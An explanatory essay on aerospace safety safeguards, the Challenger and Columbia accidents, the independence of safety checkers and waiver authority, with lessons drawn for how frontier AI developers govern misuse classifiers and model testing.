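# Procedural and management safeguards in aerospace, and what AI developers can learn from them

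## What technical, procedural and management safeguards are

A safeguard is anything an organisation puts in place to prevent an accident or limit the harm from one. In aerospace, technical safeguards are built into the hardware and software of aircraft and spacecraft, procedural safeguards are rules for how people do the work, and management safeguards are arrangements that establish who is accountable to whom. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, dates the discipline of system safety to the 1950s, when older engineering methods were no longer enough to keep aerospace systems safe, and argues that people who build and govern AI should learn from it.

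A *technical safeguard* is a protection built into the system itself. A spacecraft may have two valves on parallel lines, so that propellant still flows if one valve sticks shut. An AI developer may run a misuse classifier, a separate model that screens users' requests and blocks harmful ones, such as those for help with a weapon.

A *procedural safeguard* is a required way of doing the work. The eCFR's *System safety program*, the US federal rule for licensed rocket launches and re-entries, requires an operator to compare the data from each flight with the assumptions in its safety analyses and resolve any mismatch before the vehicle flies again. The AI counterpart would be a fixed sequence of tests that staff run before release on the exact version of the model that customers will get.

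A *management safeguard* is an arrangement of authority, money, staffing and accountability that keeps the technical and procedural safeguards in force. For example, the same launch rule requires each operator to appoint a safety official who may examine every part of its ground and flight safety operations. The official must have direct access to the mission director, who gives final approval to proceed. An AI developer's equivalent might be a head of safety who reports to the chief executive and whose staff the product team cannot reassign.

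### What a frontier AI developer does

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its work has four main stages, and things can go wrong in each. In training, the company adjusts a model on vast amounts of data until it performs well, so engineers do not write the model's behaviour line by line and cannot look it up in a design document. In testing, staff look for dangerous abilities, which can mean letting the model attempt a cyberattack inside a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from real systems. During internal use, which follows or overlaps with testing, employees have the model write code and run experiments before any customer has seen it, sometimes with access to the company's own systems. After release, the public can use the model, and some people will try to misuse it. Several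 developers have published a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that links dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Under such a framework, a company might commit to having misuse classifiers and stronger protection against theft in place before it releases a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A framework is itself a procedural safeguard and much of what it prescribes is technical, but whether staff follow it when a release date is close depends on management.

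### Why technical safeguards depend on the other two

Somebody has to specify what a misuse classifier should block. Engineers have to install it on every route by which users reach the model, and testers have to try to get round it. Managers have to keep it switched on when it slows the product down or annoys paying customers, and someone has to read its alerts and act on them. People can skip any of these steps without changing the classifier's design. Dobbe worries that they will, because defences tend to decay over time, often under financial or political pressure, and the system drifts towards higher risk.

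Risk estimates can hide this. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that analysts often take a component's failure rate from its manufacturer. That rate assumes proper maintenance, but the risk models tend to leave maintenance out. The paper makes a similar criticism of AI, where good scores on safety benchmarks describe the model but do not establish that the larger system around it is safe.

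Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 illustrates this dependence. It left Miami for Nassau on May 5, 1983, with 172 people aboard a Lockheed L-1011, which has three engines. The spare engines are a technical safeguard because the aircraft can keep flying if one fails. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1984), a low-oil-pressure light came on for one engine, so the crew shut it down and the captain turned back towards Miami. The other two engines then flamed out five minutes apart. The aircraft fell without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the first engine and landed with only that engine running. No one was injured.

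A mistake in maintaining a warning device disabled all three engines on the aircraft. The device, called a chip detector, is a magnetic plug that catches metal particles in the oil, an early sign of engine trouble. Mechanics remove it periodically for inspection. They had left the O-ring seals off each engine's master chip detector, and the oil had leaked out.

The airline had a written procedure for this job. After four oil-loss incidents, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required the airline to revise the work card, which it did in December 1981. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), a letter to the FAA, lists 12 such incidents in the 20 months before the flight, eight of them after the revision. Each time, the airline disciplined or retrained the mechanic. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Eastern agreed with that response and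 treated each incident as isolated. FAA inspectors made about 500 inspections of Eastern's activities between October 1982 and May 1983, but the principal inspector did not know whether any of them had watched a mechanic change a chip detector under the new procedure.

The NTSB faulted mechanics for not following the procedure, supervisors for repeatedly failing to make them follow it, and managers for misjudging what the earlier incidents meant. It also named the FAA's weak follow-up as a contributing cause. Retraining one mechanic at a time had not changed how the airline ran its maintenance, which was the factor the three engines had in common. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, likewise attributes the losses of the Space Shuttles Challenger and Columbia to a flawed safety culture.

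### Two barriers and one shared lapse

Some simple arithmetic gives a feel for how much a shared lapse can matter. The numbers here are illustrative and describe no real system.

Suppose two barriers stand between a hazard and an accident, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in 10,000 demands, or 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that once in 500 demands a management lapse disables both at once, for instance because an engineer has loaded the wrong configuration and nobody checks it. Write $p$ for the failure rate of one barrier, $n$ for the number of barriers and $c$ for the rate of the shared lapse. The chance that every barrier fails is then

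$$P = c + (1-c)\,p^n$$

With $p = 0.01$, $n = 2$ and $c = 0.002$, this is about 0.21%, which is about 21 times the figure without the lapse and comes almost entirely from $c$.

| Barriers | No shared lapse | Lapse once in 500 demands | Lapse once in 5,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1.20% | 1.02% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.210% | 0.030% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.200% | 0.020% |

A third barrier exposed to the same lapse cuts the failure rate only from 0.210% to 0.200%, instead of by the expected factor of 100, and is hardly worth the money. Keeping two barriers and making the lapse ten times rarer cuts the rate to 0.030%, a sevenfold improvement. An organisation in this position should therefore spend any additional money on checking configurations.

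Engineers call this common-cause failure, and NASA trains its analysts to put it in their models. Siriwardana, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a set of training slides from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, works through a system of three similar parts that fails when any two of them fail. The failure probability is

$$Q_s = 3Q_1^2 + 3Q_2 + Q_3$$

where $Q_1$ is the chance that a given part fails on its own, $Q_2$ the chance that one shared cause takes out a given pair, and $Q_3$ the chance that one shared cause takes out all three. Better parts shrink the first term quickly, because it is squared. The other two terms can stay where they are.

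The slides also list what can make separate parts fail from the same cause. Some factors are physical, such as a common design, location or environment. The organisational ones are shared procedures and shared installation, maintenance or operations staff. Two valves of different makes at opposite ends of a rocket still share a cause of failure if one crew services both from the same faulty instructions.

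The common-cause terms are hard to estimate, even in aerospace. NASA's analysts lack the launch history to estimate them directly, so they borrow generic factors from the US nuclear industry. Frontier AI developers have a much shorter record, so any claim that two AI safeguards fail independently deserves some suspicion. A developer might put one classifier on users' requests and another on the model's answers and count them as two barriers. But if both load their settings from one file, an engineer who ships the wrong file switches off both. Launch operators have a procedural safeguard against this kind of mistake. Under the eCFR rule, they must track the configuration of every safety-critical system, make sure they use the correct version, and document which version they used for each licensed activity.

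Kroll and colleagues would object that even this improved arithmetic treats an accident as a matter of parts breaking. Accidents also happen when every part works to its specification but the parts interact in a way that nobody foresaw, which is the starting point of systems-theoretic hazard analysis. The objection is a good one, and the formula does leave out some of the risk. But this does not support adding more barriers, since a third barrier is one more part to interact with the others. Kroll and colleagues also warn that organisations can carry out risk-management activities for their own sake, with no effect on the risk. For example, a configuration check that someone signs without looking does not change $c$.

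### Three kinds of independence

A checker who reports to the project manager, or whose budget the project manager controls, has reasons to check less carefully. Software engineers call checking that is free of this influence independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification means checking whether the software matches its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what its users need. NASA's inspector general, in an audit notice carried by SpaceNews, called IV&V "a critical management control" against software-related mission failure.

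The standard definitions are in IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In its 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) defined independence by three parameters:

- *Technical independence*: the checkers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own test tools, or run separate tests on the tools they share with the developers, so that a fault in a common tool cannot mask a fault in the product.
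- *Managerial independence*: the checkers belong to a separate organisation from the developers and the programme's managers. They choose what to examine, how and when, and they report findings to programme management without needing the developers' approval first.
- *Financial independence*: someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so developers cannot divert the money or use it as a threat.

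IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition, which covers whole systems and hardware as well as software. The 2004 edition also graded the five most common arrangements.

| Form | Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation does the checking | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | The lead contractor hires both developers and checkers | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
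| Integrated | A separate organisation works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff check, preferably people who did not build the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff check mainly that colleagues follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The grades are debatable. IEEE rates the modified form as financially independent because the lead contractor sets aside a separate budget for checking. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a study of the Space Shuttle's flight software, describes the same form less favourably because developers and checkers get their funding and direction from the same organisation. The stricter reading seems safer, since an organisation that sets aside a budget can usually take it back.

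The safety, reliability and quality assurance office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme, because it reported to the centre's director. It was not financially independent, because part of the money for its software checking came from the Shuttle programme office. *SWE-141*, in NASA's current handbook, now requires the checking organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent on the agency's most critical projects, which include human spaceflight and anything that costs more than $1 billion over its life. When NASA's central funds run short, though, a project must pay for the checking itself or obtain a formal waiver, and paying gives the project some influence over its checkers.

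Independence has drawbacks. The Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further a checking team is from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings take to reach them. Outsiders also have to learn a system that insiders already know. IEEE nonetheless says that regulations and standards generally require the classical form of independence for software whose failure could kill people.

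A frontier AI developer whose own employees test its models for dangerous abilities, on a budget that the development side controls, has the internal form, however able or conscientious the testers are. If the standard for lethal software carried over, safeguards against mass-casualty misuse would need outside checkers with outside funding. "Embedded" has a different meaning in AI, where an *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with lasting, staff-like access to a developer's models, systems and people. If somebody other than the developer employs and pays that assessor, the arrangement is close to IEEE's integrated form, two rows above IEEE's embedded form.

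## How management failures led to the loss of Challenger and Columbia

NASA first flew the Space Shuttle in 1981 and lost two shuttles over the next 22 years, each with a crew of seven. Challenger broke apart during launch on January 28, 1986, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, 2003, because a piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Engineers had known about both problems for years, but managers had kept approving flights.

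Both investigations treated those approvals as part of the cause. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) concluded in 1986 that the decision to launch was flawed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's culture and structure as much weight as the foam.

### Challenger: nine years of warnings about one joint

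Each Shuttle had two solid rocket boosters assembled from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, one a backup for the other, sealed each joint between segments (a "field joint"). Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Neither organization expected hot gas to touch the rings.

In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened under load, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. An open joint could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. His branch chief sent two more memos in 1978 and 1979, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either. In November 1981, the second Shuttle flight came back with 0.053 inches burned off a ring. Nobody reported this at the top-level review for the next flight.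 Marshall accepted in December 1982 that the backup might not work, and NASA then waived its own requirement for a backup. Much of the paperwork still described the joint as having a working one.

The damage became common in 1984. Field joints had shown damage on only one of the first nine flights, but more than half the missions from the tenth on had it. Technicians checked each joint by pumping air between the rings, and NASA had raised the pressure of this test to make sure it caught bad seals. But the extra pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which gave hot gas a path to them. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the commission they had known the test could contribute to the erosion.

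In January 1985 a Shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet, and soot got past the primary rings in both boosters. Thiokol then measured how well a squeezed ring springs back. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol estimated that in flight the backup ring had only a slight chance of sealing more than a third of a second after ignition.

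On a flight that April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a *launch constraint*, a formal notice that a problem is serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The managers above Marshall did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president in writing that the same failure in a field joint could kill a crew. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. The engineer who drafted the request testified that he did so because Marshall had asked him to. Marshall staff marked the problem closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake, and it did not come up as an open constraint in the review of Challenger's flight.

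### The teleconference on the eve of launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. At 8:45 that evening, Thiokol's engineers began a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, presented their recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F.

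Mulloy disputed their reading of the data. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so the launch depended on whether Thiokol reversed its recommendation.

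Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and was away for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior vice-president at the site, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer had spoken in favour of launching at any point. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

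Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that the booster was ready to fly. That evening, he said, he had felt obliged to prove that it would fail, which he could not do.

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, phoned Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager. They told him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings, an issue that Mulloy believed belonged at his own level and that he had already resolved. Marshall's director, William Lucas, also knew that Thiokol had raised a concern, but Aldrich was not his superior and Lucas did not tell him. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, later told Rogers that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

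### Columbia: 22 years of foam strikes

Foam had been breaking off the Shuttle's external fuel tank and hitting the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, since the early flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that over 22 years, managers came to see this as a maintenance issue because technicians could repair the damage after landing. Two Shuttle flights before Columbia's last, foam from the tank's bipod ramp struck one of the boosters. At the next readiness review, managers restated earlier assessments of foam loss and approved the launch. That flight landed safely, and managers did not discuss the strike at the review for Columbia.

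Foam from the bipod ramp hit Columbia's left wing 81.7 seconds after launch, and engineers found the strike on the launch videos. A group of them, the Debris Assessment Team, asked for images of the orbiter in space to check for damage. Shuttle managers refused because they saw no need. The team then had to prove that the crew was in danger without the images that could have shown it, just as Lund had been expected to prove that Challenger was unsafe to launch.

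The team fell back on Crater, a model that predicts damage from debris, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was meant for. The Boeing engineers who ran it in Houston had recently taken over the job from an experienced team in California. NASA had predicted in October 2002 that this move would increase the risk to missions, yet nobody asked the California team for help. The engineers mentioned the difference in size on the bottom line of a crowded slide. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight. Engineers at two NASA centres exchanged worried e-mails that never reached those managers.

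Managers later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they could not have done anything about the damage anyway, a view they had reached without any study. This view was also hard to correct from within, since a manager who thinks that no repair or rescue is possible has little reason to ask for pictures of the damage. The board's *Executive Summary* states that the crew could not have survived the break-up, but that does not settle what NASA might have tried while Columbia was still in orbit.

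After the accident, the chair of the Mission Management Team was also criticized over an e-mail she had sent during the flight. She had asked to see the argument for launching after the earlier bipod strike, and in the e-mail she called it "lousy". The board took this as an admission that the readiness review had rubber-stamped the launch.

### What was wrong with NASA's safety organisation

No one invited a safety representative to the Challenger teleconference. The Rogers Commission discussed this in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program." Seventeen years later, safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia's wing, but NASA had not given them the means to disagree, and they hardly spoke.

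The safety office at the Johnson Space Center in Houston had little managerial independence in practice. The head of its Shuttle division held four roles across the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters. He advised the programme manager on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

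Funding made this worse. The Shuttle programme bought safety services from the centres, so its budget affected how much safety work it got, and the experts' livelihoods depended on the programme they were checking. The programme manager, who was responsible for the safety of the whole Shuttle, had a safety staff of one. The wider safety organisation could not carry out its own detailed analyses, so in meetings its staff could either endorse the engineers' work or argue with people who had more data.

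Neither investigation used the three kinds of independence in the IEEE standard, but their findings fit them well.

| Independence missing | Before Challenger | Before Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial | Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware | One official held four roles across centre, programme and headquarters |
| Financial | The human spaceflight programme funded the safety offices | Programmes bought safety services from the people meant to oversee them |
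| Technical | At headquarters, two people gave the Shuttle 25% and 10% of their time for reliability and quality work | The programme manager had a one-person safety staff, and safety offices lacked analysts of their own |

The one-person staff is the hardest to classify because it is primarily a shortage of people. It belongs under technical independence because one person cannot independently understand a vehicle as complicated as the Shuttle. This gap probably mattered most for the foam. Even a well-funded safety officer with a clear reporting line would have needed to know what a block of foam does to a wing panel, and NASA had not tested that. The board ran the tests after the accident.

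A frontier AI developer could recreate this arrangement without meaning to. Its head of safety might also be responsible for shipping the model. Its testers might get their computing budget from the product group, and its reviewers might see only the results the developers choose to give them.

### Normalization of deviance, step by step

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger decision and named the pattern. As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises her idea, people at NASA gradually redefined anomalies as normal under pressure to be efficient, keep to production schedules, respect the hierarchy and follow rules. The investigators' account of the O-rings shows the steps.

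1. *Designers set an expectation.* No hot gas should reach the rings.
2. *Something departs from it and no accident follows.* The second Shuttle flight lands safely with a burned ring.
3. *Engineers explain the departure and work out a limit.* Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Erosion up to the limit became acceptable, with a margin of about 5%.
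4. *The accepted departure drops out of the reports.* The booster project did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so it did not log it as one. Later, NASA's problem database contained only those foam strikes that somebody had declared to be anomalies.
5. *A larger departure occurs, and people explain that too.* The nozzle ring that failed to seal in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Marshall blamed a leak test that had missed a bad seal, raised the test pressure for that joint, and kept flying.

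People in this sequence can end up taking a large risk without ever deciding to. Each decision is small and comes with an engineering argument, and each safe landing seems to confirm the decision before it.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, criticized that last inference in an appendix to its report. He compared it to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next is safe. A short calculation supports him. If each flight has a chance $p$ of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is $(1-p)^{24}$. For $p$ = 4%, or one disaster in 25 flights, a vehicle would still have about a 38% chance of reaching its 25th flight, which was Challenger's last, with a perfect record. The formula also assumes that every flight has the same risk, but none of the 24 had launched in such cold.

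An AI developer could follow the same steps. Suppose its policy requires a misuse classifier to stop 99% of test attacks, and a new model's classifier stops 98%. Staff explain the shortfall and release the model, no harm comes to light, and 98% becomes the standard for the next model. NASA at least recovered its boosters and could measure the burned rubber, whereas the developer may never see any evidence that its model was successfully misused.

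### Whether hindsight makes the signals look clearer

NASA's managers did not have the benefit of hindsight to tell them which of the agency's many problems would be fatal. Boisjoly admitted during the teleconference that he could not quantify his concern, and somebody pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. NASA officials later said they had rejected the engineers' first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Even Marshall's head of reliability and quality said that the trend in O-ring damage was obvious only when someone assembled the figures in the right way.

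Temperature is a good test of this objection. That night, managers compared only the flights that had damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, three had damaged field joints. All four flights at 63°F or colder did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is

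$$\binom{7}{4} \Big/ \binom{24}{4} = \frac{35}{10{,}626}$$

or about 1 in 300. This overstates the case somewhat, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. Damage is also not the same as failure, and all four of the cold flights had come home. But the figures were available before the launch, and nobody needed to know about the accident to include the undamaged flights.

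The hindsight objection therefore holds against one charge but not another. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, reports the commission's view that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. "Predictable" seems too strong, since even Boisjoly had described the joint's chances as a "jump ball", meaning that it could go either way. The more modest charge, that managers had specific warnings and did not find out more, does not rely on hindsight, because Boisjoly wrote his memo six months before the launch and the Debris Assessment Team asked for its images while Columbia was still flying.

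### Whether the theory excuses the managers

Even if the whole organisation drifted, there is evidence that individuals also did something wrong. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. NASA also required project offices to report launch constraints to the programme manager, but Marshall did not report this one.

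Normalization explains the years before the launch much better than the evening before it. It accounts for six waivers in a row from a manager who believed he had a margin. But on January 27 the engineers were refusing to accept something new, a launch far colder than any before it, and their recommendation was overturned in less than three hours. A displeased customer and a tight schedule are a simpler explanation for the reversal, although Mason denied that NASA's comments influenced him much. For Columbia, the board likewise found that pressure to launch a part of the International Space Station on time affected how managers saw the foam.

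The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's agreement with Vaughan is also weaker support than it looks, because she largely wrote one chapter of its report. Explaining a decision does not excuse it, so one can hold Mulloy responsible for not telling Aldrich about the O-rings and still think that a replacement with the same incentives and reporting lines might well have done the same. The board warned that when investigators stop at the person nearest to the failure, everyone is left believing that the problem has been solved.

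### Why the reforms after 1986 did not hold

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. The office was to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes. NASA created a safety office at headquarters in July 1986. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the office's head had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and that work still depended on the programmes and centres for money.

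The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the new arrangement in 1990 and found that NASA still "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". Most of the effort had gone into the headquarters office, while safety offices at the field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The auditors proposed funding safety centrally, and most NASA safety managers apparently agreed that this would make them independent. NASA had still not made this change when Columbia flew in 2003.

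As budgets tightened, NASA began in 1996 to hand much of the Shuttle's operation to a single contractor, the United Space Alliance. NASA moved from inspecting the work to reviewing the contractor's data, and it cut mandatory inspections by more than half. NASA's outside safety panel reviewed the contract that November and found no unacceptable new risks. Weaknesses appeared later, as experienced engineers changed jobs and less experienced people took over supervising contractors.

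After several close calls, NASA appointed a Shuttle Independent Assessment Team in 1999. The team concluded that the programme was using past success to justify greater risk, that cost-cutting was eroding its ability to manage risk, and that its safety organisation was not independent enough. These problems were close to the ones that would destroy Columbia more than three years later. NASA responded by appointing another team, whose plan emphasised open communication and trust. In 2001 NASA's inspector general criticised the overlapping duties of the safety official at Johnson Space Center, who still had them in 2003. In 2002 a task force again told NASA that it lacked a truly independent safety function with the power to halt work.

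NASA's 1986 reforms changed the organisation chart at headquarters but left funding and analysts where they were. Managers could therefore weaken the safety organisation through ordinary budget decisions, without openly reversing a reform. Outside reviewers noticed but could only make recommendations, which looked less urgent after each successful flight. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended moving control of technical requirements and waivers from the Shuttle programme to an independent authority funded directly by headquarters.

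## Who sets safety requirements and who may waive them

Until 2003 the Shuttle programme controlled the schedule and budget, and it also controlled the technical requirements and decided when to waive them. The board's proposal would have separated these two responsibilities. A *waiver* is a recorded permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. Most large engineering projects need some, because engineers write requirements years in advance and a few turn out not to fit. Waivers become a problem when the person who grants them will also be blamed for a delay.

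### What happens when a project cannot meet a requirement

NASA's *Waiver Process*, a set of slides from the years after the Columbia accident, uses the example of a pressure tank. NASA requires the tank to have a safety factor of $N$, meaning it must withstand $N$ times the expected load. The project in the example has set itself a stricter factor, $N+m$. If its engineers want to replace a composite tank with a metal one, the project can approve the change and notify the next level up. It can also give up the extra margin $m$ on its own authority. But to go below $N$, it must ask a *technical authority*, a person or office outside project management that owns the safety requirements and alone may waive them.

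The project makes its request on a standard form. Under NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a project could attach several requests to one waiver early on, but had to submit each one separately after a set milestone. This made it harder for a serious request to get through in a batch of trivial ones.

A simple model shows what changes when the decision moves. Suppose that meeting a requirement would cost $D$ in delay, and that ignoring it adds a probability $p$ of an accident that costs $L$. Looking only at money, the organisation as a whole gains from a waiver when

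$$pL < D$$

If a delay costs $10 million and an accident costs $5 billion, the break-even risk of an accident is $p$ = 0.2%. A project manager might count the full cost of the delay but only a tenth of the cost of the accident, perhaps because the accident would probably happen years later, under someone else. That manager could in good faith accept a risk of up to 2%, ten times the break-even level.

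A technical authority with no stake in the schedule avoids this bias but may have the opposite one, since someone unaffected by delays has little reason to accept any risk. The arrangement therefore also needs a senior person who can settle disputes between the two sides.

### How waivers piled up on the Shuttle

NASA kept a *critical items list* of parts whose failure could be disastrous. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined it, the list included 5,396 hazards. Of these, 4,222 were in the top category, Criticality 1/1R, meaning a failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these top-category hazards, or 77%.

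NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a component. Many waivers were probably unavoidable, since a spacecraft cannot carry a spare wing, for example. But a waiver rests on what engineers knew when they wrote it, and more than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without review. Each of these more than 1,160 waivers permitted flight with a potentially fatal weakness, based on analysis at least a decade old. Reviewing the whole list once a year would have meant reviewing about 13 waivers every working day.

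The arguments for waivers were also of doubtful quality. The board quotes a 1988 review of Shuttle risk management, whose committee considered the waiver process subjective and found few consistent criteria for approving or rejecting waivers. The written justifications seemed biased towards proving that a design was safe, and some ignored significant evidence against it. The committee found no independent assessment of these justifications.

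Columbia's heat protection was on the critical items list, and NASA had a hazard report about debris strikes. Managers did not question that report at the readiness review after the earlier bipod strike. NASA had identified the right hazard, but it had become one entry among thousands in the paperwork.

### Two Navy programmes that the board admired

Naval Reactors, run jointly by the US Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion from design to disposal. An independent division of Naval Reactors sets the limits within which the fleet operates the reactors. The director serves for at least eight years, so a programme manager who dislikes a ruling cannot simply wait for a new director. Staff record the reasons for every technical requirement, and engineers considering a waiver need these reasons to judge the danger of relaxing a limit.

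Leaders at Naval Reactors also ask for dissent. When nobody offers any, managers have to critique the proposal themselves. On the eve of the Challenger launch, by contrast, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and silence counted as agreement.

By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the true accident rate were $r$ per reactor-year, the chance of such a record would be about $e^{-5500r}$, which drops below 5% once $r$ exceeds roughly 1 in 1,800. A higher rate is therefore unlikely, but the record cannot show that the risk is zero.

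The Navy's other programme, SUBSAFE, is meant to prevent submarines from flooding and to help them recover if they do. The Navy started it two months after the loss of the Thresher in 1963. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could go and how it could manoeuvre until it had passed an independent recertification. SUBSAFE has few waivers. A programme manager who wants to relax a requirement needs approval from the organisation that owns it and from a separate organisation that verifies compliance. The board found SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure, whereas NASA expected its programme manager to balance cost, schedule and safety.

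SUBSAFE's loss record is harder to interpret. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, Thresher just before the programme began and Scorpion in 1968, and had lost no others by 2003. One loss on each side of the starting date is little evidence of the programme's effect. A proper comparison would cover a much longer period before 1963 and separate the submarines that had passed recertification from those still waiting for it.

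The board also picked these programmes because they had done well. It did not compare them with programmes that had similar arrangements and a poor record, so the comparison cannot show how much of their success came from the division of authority. In a related criticism, *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005) argues that research on highly reliable organisations has concentrated on relatively simple systems that do not push the limits of technology as NASA does.

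### The powers in recommendation R7.5-1

The board wanted NASA to create an independent Technical Engineering Authority. Recommendation R7.5-1, in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations*, gives it eight powers as a minimum:

- develop and maintain technical standards for all Shuttle projects
- act as the only body that can grant waivers to those standards
- analyse trends and risks, from single subsystems up to the whole enterprise
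- own the systems for analysing how parts fail and for reporting hazards
- analyse hazards across the vehicle as a whole
- decide what is an anomaly and what is not
- verify independently that a vehicle is ready to launch
- approve the terms of the recertification that the Shuttle would need to fly beyond 2010

NASA headquarters was to fund the authority directly, and the authority was to have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. Under a separate recommendation, NASA was to report to Congress every year on its progress.

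The power to define anomalies closes a gap in NASA's records that mattered before the Columbia accident. NASA's problem database left out any foam strike that nobody had declared an anomaly, and the board found that this masked the full extent of the trend. Under R7.5-1, a project could no longer keep a problem out of the records by deciding that it was normal.

The board distinguished this kind of authority from a safety office that only oversees. The programme can ignore a safety office's comments on an engineering decision, but it has to persuade an authority that owns the requirement, because that authority makes the decision. This would shift the burden of proof, which had fallen on the engineers before both accidents, to the programme.

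### What NASA built

NASA (2004) accepted the board's findings and promised to comply with its recommendations. It had already formed the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which runs independent tests and analysis for programmes across the agency. A plan for an Independent Technical Authority followed in March 2005, and gave senior engineers, called *technical warrant holders*, the power to approve technical requirements, and any changes to them, for particular systems. The warrant holders had their own budgets and reporting lines, and relied on *trusted agents*, engineers who also had jobs on the projects.

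NASA has since changed this design. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, there are now three kinds of technical authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. Formal authority passes from NASA's administrator through the associate administrator to the heads of these fields, then to the directors of NASA's centres, who delegate it to selected individuals. These individuals approve changes and waivers to the requirements they are responsible for. The project manager cannot overrule them by granting a waiver, but remains responsible for the project's safety and success.

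Under NASA's *NPR 8715.3E*, the chief of safety and mission assurance delegates most decisions about relief from mission assurance requirements to each project's technical authority, but keeps the decisions in a few areas, including orbital debris.

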